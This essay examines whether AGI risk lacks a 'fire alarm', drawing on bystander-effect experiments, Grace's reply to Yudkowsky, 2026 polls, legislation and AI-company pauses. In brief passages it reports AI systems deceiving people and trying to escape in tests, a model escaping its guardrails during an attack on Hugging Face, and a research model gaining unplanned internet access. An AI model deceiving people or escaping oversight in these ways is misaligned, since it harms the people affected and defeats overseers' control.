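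Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers led by Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 44 years. Others were asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, which is nearly the same question, and the figure was 121 years. Yudkowsky takes the gap as a sign that researchers say what sounds respectable. But a commenter noted that the second group had first given dates for a series of particular jobs, and they may have pushed the last date back to be consistent with those answers. People filling in a survey also don't have colleagues watching them, so the gap is poor evidence of embarrassment, though it is good evidence that the forecasts were unreliable.

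Another commenter used a die to show why AGI might never seem to get closer. If you roll a 20-sided die until you get a 1, you should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If AGI depends on breakthroughs that arrive at random, forecasters could correctly keep giving the same estimate of the time remaining until the last moment.

This supports the third premise but weakens the second, because the forecasters' uncertainty would be genuine. It also shows why genuine uncertainty is no reason to wait. If someone needs five rolls to prepare, there is about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95^5) that the 1 will come up in that time. But AI progress isn't much like rolling a die, because test scores and the length of the tasks that AI can complete have risen fairly steadily.

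### Whether the students were embarrassed

Yudkowsky's figures match the 1968 paper, but he makes small mistakes about the procedure, such as describing the tests of lone students as a later variation when they were part of the same experiment. His explanation is a larger problem, because Latané and Darley concluded from their interviews that the students who stayed had decided there was no fire, rather than merely being too embarrassed to report one.

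Yudkowsky can reply with his second premise, because people who mistake embarrassment for doubt will report doubt. Grace (2021), who disagrees with much of the essay, accepts this point. She writes that the students' answers are what you might expect from people who see ambiguous evidence and don't want to seem scared. She also describes a filmed rerun of the experiment, in which some of the people sitting among actors do not look relaxed. One woman said afterwards that she had looked to the others for a reaction and "kind of needed prodding".

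That remark could mean that the woman wanted permission to act, or that she wanted to know what the others thought of the smoke. If a student's sincere statement that there was no fire counts as hidden embarrassment, no interview could be evidence against Yudkowsky's account, so the interviews can't be evidence for it either. The experiment doesn't settle whether his account is right.

The answer matters because the two problems have different solutions. Suppose Ann and Ben are sitting in a smoky room, and each would report the smoke in private if they thought the chance of a fire was above 10%. Ann doesn't mind looking foolish, but the others' calm has convinced her that the chance is only 5%. Ben thinks it is 12%, but he dreads making a fuss and won't get up in front of the others unless he thinks it is above 36%.

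Now they both smell burning, which triples the odds each of them gives to a fire. Ann's estimate rises to about 14%, and she goes for help. Ben's rises to 29%, but he stays where he is, even though he thinks a fire is about twice as likely as she does.

If most people who work on AI are like Ann, better evidence of danger will persuade them one by one, without a fire alarm. If they are like Ben, moderately better evidence may have no effect until they can speak privately or see that others agree. Yudkowsky's pessimism makes sense in the second case, but the smoke experiment gives little reason to think that Ben is more typical than Ann.

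### Grace's reply

Grace is agnostic about whether AGI will have a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. She doubts that it matters much, because fires hardly have one in that sense either. In the filmed rerun, a fire alarm was also ringing, and the subjects surrounded by actors still stayed in the room. In a second film, people who heard an alarm waited to be told what to do, and left quickly once a fire warden told them. Grace also collected a month of tweets about people ignoring alarms. In one, an employee described having to interrupt a meeting to get everyone out, and the people who hesitated included representatives of the town fire marshal.

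These are only anecdotes, and anyone who looks for people ignoring alarms will find some. But together with Kinateder and Warren's results, they show that an alarm doesn't reliably free people from the influence of a calm group. Grace thinks alarms work in several ways, such as waking sleeping people, making an unbearable noise and conveying an order from someone with authority. They may also make leaving less embarrassing, but she doubts this is their main function.

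Grace argues that people normally respond to danger by talking. Someone casually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person says it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Each remark makes it a little easier for the next person to sound worried. Embarrassment slows this down and sometimes stops it. Grace recalls standing in a city square with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. The others joked about it and changed the subject, while she stayed worried and secretly looked it up on her phone. Even so, she expects social pressure in a large population to produce "a slower ratcheting of concern" rather than paralysis.

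The 1968 experiment can't show whether being with others delays people from reporting smoke or stops them altogether, because each trial ended after six minutes. Two of the three reports from groups came late, which is slight evidence for Grace's view that it delays them.

Her account does make the outcome depend heavily on who is in the room. Suppose ten people notice smoke. The first will leave whatever the others do, the second will leave once one person has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on. All ten get out. But if the second person also needs to see two people go, only the first leaves, even though the group is almost as worried as before. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter made this point about riots. Concern about AI could likewise spread widely without any alarm or stall for trivial reasons.

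Grace also cites historical cases in which people acted on a danger without any single event that settled the matter. A few scientists' worries about particular experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, led to the Asilomar conference of 1975, although other scientists objected until the end. Bans on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer followed a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, but some people had already been worried enough to investigate. Even the bombing of Hiroshima, perhaps the clearest alarm in history, had not made Japan surrender by the time the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

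Grace also questions whether fear of looking scared is the right explanation. Many harmless acts feel just as awkward in front of others, such as wearing a cape or being the first to dance. She thinks she would find it hard to leave a room full of people with questionnaires even if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window. Walking out may seem like a bid for the others to follow, which is embarrassing if nobody does. Yudkowsky made a similar suggestion about status in 2009. If this is right, saying "I'm going outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person" should make leaving easier, whereas if people are afraid of seeming scared, it should make leaving harder. Grace guesses that it would help, but nobody seems to have tested it.

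Grace points out that a group that does less than a lone person isn't necessarily making a mistake, because three people have more information than one. This argument is weak for the students, who were all looking at the same smoke and hardly spoke, but stronger for AI researchers, who know different things and can compare what they know.

### Her proposed remedies

Grace lists sixteen ways to reduce the influence of social pressure. Bystander research gives some support to several of them.

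She suggests discussing risks in small groups before large ones, because it is easier to admit to a worry in front of one person than fifty. Pairs of friends in Latané and Rodin's experiment often talked about the crash they had heard, and they helped more than pairs of strangers. She also wants some people to be the first to worry in public. The evidence that this helps is more mixed. In the subway experiment, once one passenger helped, a second often joined in, but in Korte's experiment, men who heard others exclaim in alarm were, if anything, less likely to help.

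Another proposal is for AI companies to have an equivalent of the fire warden, a person with the authority to stop a project. This fits the finding that people told they were group leaders were more willing to intervene. It also resembles the psychologist Robert Cialdini's advice, repeated in *Bystander Apathy*, that someone who needs help should point to one bystander and ask that person. But a warden whose salary depends on a project may find it hard to stop that project.

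Organisations can also make rules in advance. A dean who requires students to leave their dormitory when the alarm rings doesn't have to feel foolish each time. Individuals can also write down beforehand what would make them act, so that they notice if they later make excuses. Deciding in advance seems to be one of her best ideas, because it reduces embarrassment and makes it harder for standards to shift gradually.

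Finally, Grace suggests building a fire alarm for AI, since fire alarms are inventions. Some measure of risk would trigger a public warning, with a call for particular people to take a particular precaution. She adds that the measure "needn't be accurate at all". That is hard to accept, because people soon learn to ignore repeated false alarms, as several of her own tweets suggest.

### What Yudkowsky could say in return

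Yudkowsky could accept most of Grace's history. He claimed that no alarm will come for AGI, and the lack of alarms for other dangers doesn't refute that. Grace's examples show that people eventually act, but not that they act in time. Suppose social pressure doubles the time a society needs to respond to a threat, from five years to ten. The delay is unfortunate, but the response still comes in time if the threat will take thirty years to become serious. If AGI arrives in seven years, the response comes too late to help. Grace admits that the normal process of escalating concern "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

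There is also some evidence that people do wait for an alarm, although Grace doubts it. In *Warning shots*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum admits to having assumed that a warning would come and that politicians would then wake up to the risk. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post that favours halting frontier AI development, many people are waiting for more evidence. But they may be waiting because the present evidence doesn't convince them, rather than because they want permission to act on a belief they already hold.

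In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. One page of its online supplement, *The Lemoine Effect*, contains the best answer to Grace, though it isn't framed as a reply to her. The page is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person raises every alarm about AI too early. Others rightly dismiss it, and afterwards nobody can easily raise it again, even when the technology has improved. On this view, the early remarks that Grace relies on to start a conversation can also make the subject harder to discuss later.

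Unlike the 2017 argument, this one doesn't depend on anyone hiding fear. People could sincerely dismiss a danger because they remember dismissing it before. That would still be a mistake, because a false alarm about a weak AI is little evidence about the danger of a stronger one.

The Lemoine effect is probably real in some cases, but it can't be as general as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They write that by 2025, AI systems had already deceived people and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the public had shown little concern. If those early cases had stopped everyone from worrying, people should have ignored later ones too. But Mowshowitz reports that in July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped its guardrails and was involved in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require companies to be able to shut their models down.

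*Will there be warning shots?*, another page of the supplement, adds that a clear disaster might teach people the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Covid. Some researchers had worried for years about experiments that make viruses more infectious or lethal, but they continued "largely unfettered" in August 2025, five years into the pandemic. A year later, according to Mowshowitz, the US government banned federal funding for dangerous research of this kind but did not ban research funded by others. This looks more like Grace's slow ratchet than paralysis, but it would be far too slow for a danger that allows only one chance.

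### Comparing the waiting room with AGI

The students' situation differed from that of people facing AGI in at least five ways, some of which should make inaction less likely and others more likely.

| | Smoke-filled room | AGI | Effect on inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Six minutes | Probably years | Mostly less likely |
| Other people present | Strangers who barely spoke | People who argue in public | Less likely |
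| What acting requires | One report to a member of staff | Costly action by many companies and governments | More likely |
| Who gains from the hazard | Nobody | AI companies and their investors | More likely |
| The danger | Harmless, as the experimenters knew | Experts disagree | More likely, though perhaps with good reason |

With years to respond, people can look for evidence, find allies and learn what their colleagues think, none of which the students did in six minutes. But a long wait also makes it easy to put things off, even for someone who is alone. Yudkowsky noticed that people who planned to donate to his research institute "next year" often still planned to donate "next year" a year later. Smoke also gets thicker until ignoring it hurts. AI may not give people that kind of warning, because, as *Will there be warning shots?* puts it, an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence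 doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that people debate AI openly. Pluralistic ignorance depends on people not knowing that others are worried, and by 2026 the worries were hard to miss. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) describes how a researcher resigned from Anthropic that September, accusing the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen disagreed just as openly, and none of the three is trying to look calm while checking how the others react.

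Silence could still persist in particular places. Grace argues that people mostly care about criticism from their own side. A researcher whose whole team is relaxed about AI may hesitate to seem alarmed, even if many strangers online are worried. The smoke experiment fits such a team much better than it fits the public debate.

Responding to signs of AGI is much harder than responding to the smoke, which the students only had to report to a member of staff. There is no such person to tell about AGI, and Yudkowsky's institute recommends halting the development of more capable general AI. If five companies all had to stop, and each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five would agree is only about 33% (0.8^5), compared with over 99.9% if one were enough. Each company also has reason to fear that its competitors will carry on, and removing everyone's embarrassment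 would solve neither problem.

The students also had no financial stake in the smoke. AI companies make money from the technology that may be dangerous, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence "even in their own minds". This is plausible, although companies also have an incentive to exaggerate how close they are to AGI, since that attracts investors. Senator Bernie Sanders has compared AI to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which people ignore scientists who warn that a comet will hit the Earth. In some ways this is a closer comparison than the smoke-filled room, because one character is a businessman who hopes to mine the comet, and a clearer warning wouldn't have changed his mind.

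The last difference is that well-informed people disagree about the danger of AGI, which makes inaction harder to interpret. In the experiment, the smoke was harmless, so the students who thought there was no fire were right. We still think they should have reported it, because they couldn't have known that and checking would have taken almost no effort. On AGI, Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, while Carl Franzen worries more that people will use AI to oppress and kill one another. Someone who has read both and does nothing may be holding back out of embarrassment, but may also find Franzen more convincing or have no idea what would help. Calling the signs of AGI "smoke" and the people who ignore them "bystanders" assumes that the worried side is right.

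The disagreement matters less for minor precautions than for drastic ones. A student who reports smoke is only asking somebody to take a look, which is sensible even if the chance of a fire is 5%. Asking for outside testing of new AI models is similar. A worldwide halt is more like evacuating the building and keeping it closed, and people can reasonably want stronger evidence before they agree to that.

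## The five steps applied to warning signs of AGI

By the end of 2026, both small and drastic precautions had supporters in AI companies and in Congress. We now have a record of how people have responded to AI, as well as predictions of how they will. Latané and Darley's five steps (notice, interpret, take responsibility, know what to do, act) can help identify where the response stalls, but only if people actually go through similar steps.

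### Whether the steps form a sequence

Several surveys support the sequence. *Measurement of the bystander intervention model for bullying and sexual harassment* (2014) reports that among 562 secondary-school students, progress on each step depended on progress on the step before. *Individual and contextual level predictors of progression* found the same among 788 high-school students.

A distant war is more like AGI than bullying is, because it unfolds slowly and most people never see the victims. *Measuring global bystander intervention and exploring its antecedents for helping refugees* (Albayrak-Aydemir and Gleibs, 2020) surveyed 306 British and 295 German adults about Syrian refugees. Each step predicted the next, except that knowing how to help did not predict whether people supported the refugees politically, wanted to help them, or did a small task to raise money for them.

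| Average agreement, from 1 to 7 | British | German |
|---|---|---|
| I have noticed the situation | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| It is an emergency | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| I have a responsibility to help | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| I know how to help | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The scores drop sharply at the responsibility step. Part of the drop may come from the wording, since it is easier to agree that there is a war in Syria than that one has a personal duty to relieve the suffering. Diffusion of responsibility could also explain part of the drop, but the researchers left their measure of it out of the analysis.

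The importance of each step also depended on the kind of help. Support for pro-refugee policies correlated more strongly with seeing an emergency (about 0.7 in both countries) than with feeling responsible (0.6 in Britain and 0.5 in Germany). This makes sense because a voter can want the government to act without feeling personally obliged to help. If the same holds for AI, the public could support new laws without getting past the second step, seeing an emergency.

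Feeling responsible correlated strongly with saying one wanted to help the refugees (about 0.7), but barely with helping them in a task where each sentence typed out earned them two pence (0.14 in Britain and 0.11 in Germany). Surveys of what people want done about AI probably also overstate what they would do themselves.

Karasavva and Mikami (2024), in *I'll Be There for You?*, found a bigger break in the sequence. They showed more than 1,000 Canadian students a made-up Twitter timeline containing one cruel comment and asked what they would do about it. Noticing the comment predicted seeing it as a problem, which predicted feeling responsible. But feeling responsible did not predict knowing what to do, and knowing what to do did not predict acting. Students who thought the comment was more serious were less sure how to respond.

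In both studies, almost anyone could have helped, since it only took typing a sentence or sending a kind message. Not knowing how to help was therefore unlikely to stop many people, but it could stop far more when the task is to make AI development safer.

Neither study can show that one step causes the next, because people answered all the questions in one sitting. Someone may report feeling responsible because they have already decided to help. *Factors associated with bystander intervention in cyberbullying* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 reports and found that most had this weakness and relied on what people said about themselves.

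In fast emergencies, people may not work through the steps. In *The relation between bystanders’ behavioral reactivity to distress and later helping behavior*, 29 Barcelona supporters watched a virtual fight break out in a bar, and those who described their decision as a reflex intervened more. People have much more time to deliberate about AI, so the five-step model may suit it better than a bar fight. But it is still safer to treat the steps as a list of obstacles than as a sequence that everyone follows.

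### Notice and interpret

Most Americans have noticed that AI is advancing quickly and dislike the pace. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too fast".

This is weak evidence that people see an emergency, though, because someone can think AI is moving too fast out of concern about jobs, electricity bills or schoolwork. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same about protecting workers. The pollsters also didn't ask people what they thought other Americans believed. If most of the 64% thought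 they were in the minority, that would be pluralistic ignorance, but if they guessed about right, it would be hard to attribute their inaction to misjudging what others think.

Some evidence suggests that other people's reactions matter at this step. In both Britain and Germany, Albayrak-Aydemir and Gleibs found that people were less likely to see an emergency if those around them seemed unsure that refugees needed help. The Canadian students took the comment less seriously if they thought others would see nothing wrong with it. But people often assume that others agree with them, and they choose friends who do, so the correlation could arise even if nobody was misled by others pretending to be calm.

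Political leaders disagree openly about how to interpret the signs. On 14 September, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Within three weeks he had announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By December, the task force had given developers of the most advanced models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

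Trump may have changed his mind, or he may have responded to voters without changing his views much. Either way, he publicly denied the danger and then had someone check for it, unlike a student who is privately worried and keeps quiet. Ortutay and Sanders report that he resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. That is a claim about the harm a slowdown would do, and a person could believe it and still think the danger is real.

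### Take responsibility

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies warned in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

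Signing was public, and the signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Yudkowsky describes a fire alarm as serving much the same purpose, but the signatories made this alarm themselves, and no single event forced them to.

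If many other employees had been worried but afraid to go first, the list might have grown quickly once it was public. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the day of release, and the statement's website later listed 1,171, about 3% more. This is slight evidence against there having been many such employees. But the organisers may have reached most of the willing people before the release or stopped collecting names, and some employees may still have feared their managers.

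The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." A sceptic could call the statement large-scale diffusion of responsibility, because people who build the technology, some of them with the power to slow it down, asked somebody else to deal with the problem. But a bystander whose sense of duty has weakened in this way usually supposes that another person will help, which is nearly the opposite of the signatories' complaint.

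A player in the volunteer's dilemma who expects nobody else to act should volunteer, but an AI company that stops alone may achieve little. So it is sensible to ask a government to act, since a government can bind all the companies in its territory at once. Asking is also convenient, because an executive can take credit for requesting a law and carry on as before while Congress debates it.

Campaigners also want the government to take charge, but for a different reason. In a September letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition of organisations argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules" and that voluntary steps were not enough. Yet many people doubt that the government can handle the responsibility it has been given. Only 31% of adults in the September poll approved of how Trump was handling AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do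 a good job.

### Know what to do

People who agree that something should be done about AI disagree about what to do. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the head of Anthropic proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside companies. He would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

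*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants much more. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the group would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing.

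Both sides have stated their positions in full, and neither seems afraid to speak up. They disagree about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and that a domestic law therefore can't be enough. Better evidence on that question might help them agree, but telling them that worrying is socially acceptable would not.

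Members of Congress have also moved from general concern to specific plans. Hashim and colleagues describe three major proposals under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the third, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft.

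### Act

None of the three proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, senators from opposite parties, pressed congressional leaders that month for a vote on their own bill. Two of the three proposals were only days old in early December, so it is too soon to count them as failures. But even if Congress votes soon, action might be slow, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

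Companies can move faster, and two have already paused or delayed work on their models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He says no incident prompted the delay.

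This record is evidence against general paralysis. The students would have given up almost nothing by reporting the smoke, whereas Anthropic gave up six weeks in a race where, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also acted before anything had gone wrong, without waiting for a rival to do the same.

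Critics can reply that the action is tiny relative to the stakes. According to Lifland, Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. That is at most half a day for each week of delayed pretraining, mainly because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

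| Measure | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The table gives the group's median estimates for the two waiting periods. Anthropic has adopted the shorter one as an experiment. Both rows assume that companies follow the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimates for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. All the estimates come from a model of a process that has never happened, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

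The two readings are compatible. A six-week delay can be a serious sacrifice for one company and still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The figure of two or three days also leaves out what Anthropic said the delay was for. If the company uses the time to make its model harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day, but the public has no good way to check whether it does.

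### Bystander inhibition or something else

The shortfall seems to come more from competition and disagreement than from bystander inhibition. The people with the most power to act have publicly said they are worried, so embarrassment about seeming worried can't be holding them back now. Amodei even describes a case where an audience that rewards caution makes companies more likely to act. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice.

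Inhibition could still matter among people who haven't spoken, such as politicians who fear sounding like cranks. It could also affect how much people ask for. A chief executive who is comfortable proposing a 60-day wait might feel foolish proposing a five-year halt, and so might come to sincerely believe a halt is unrealistic.

People's stated reasons can't settle this, because competition with China is a much more respectable reason for doing nothing than fear of what others will think. Companies also have money at stake, and few executives will name that as their motive. Changing one obstacle at a time and seeing what people do would be more informative.

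| If the main obstacle is | The change that should increase action most |
|---|---|
| Fear of looking foolish | Letting people act or answer anonymously |
| A mistaken belief that others are calm | Telling people what their colleagues privately think |
| Competition | A binding agreement that covers rivals |
| Disagreement about the danger | Better evidence |
| Financial interest | Removing the person's stake in the outcome |

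The events of 2026 don't distinguish between these explanations. After the July statement made employees' worries public, company leaders called for a slowdown in September and Anthropic delayed its training in the autumn. That order is consistent with a group losing its inhibitions. But there were also whistleblowers that summer, and what the coalition's letter to the Senate called a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents", so the evidence of danger changed at the same time as the social climate.

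A survey experiment inside AI companies could do better. Researchers could ask employees whether their company should delay its next model by three months, and randomly assign them to answer anonymously or under their own names. If 60% said yes anonymously and 50% said yes by name, that would be a clear sign of inhibition. With about 400 people in each group, the experiment would have a four in five chance of detecting a difference of that size. Researchers could also show some of the named answers only to colleagues and others only to managers, to tell fear of colleagues from fear of the boss.

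The researchers could then ask everyone who answered anonymously about two more cases. In one, most of their colleagues privately favour the delay but rival companies carry on. In the other, colleagues are divided but every rival has signed an enforceable agreement to delay too. If support rose from 60% to 65% in the first case and to 85% in the second, competition would be the much larger obstacle, and an agreement between companies would help more than any measure that made employees feel freer to speak.
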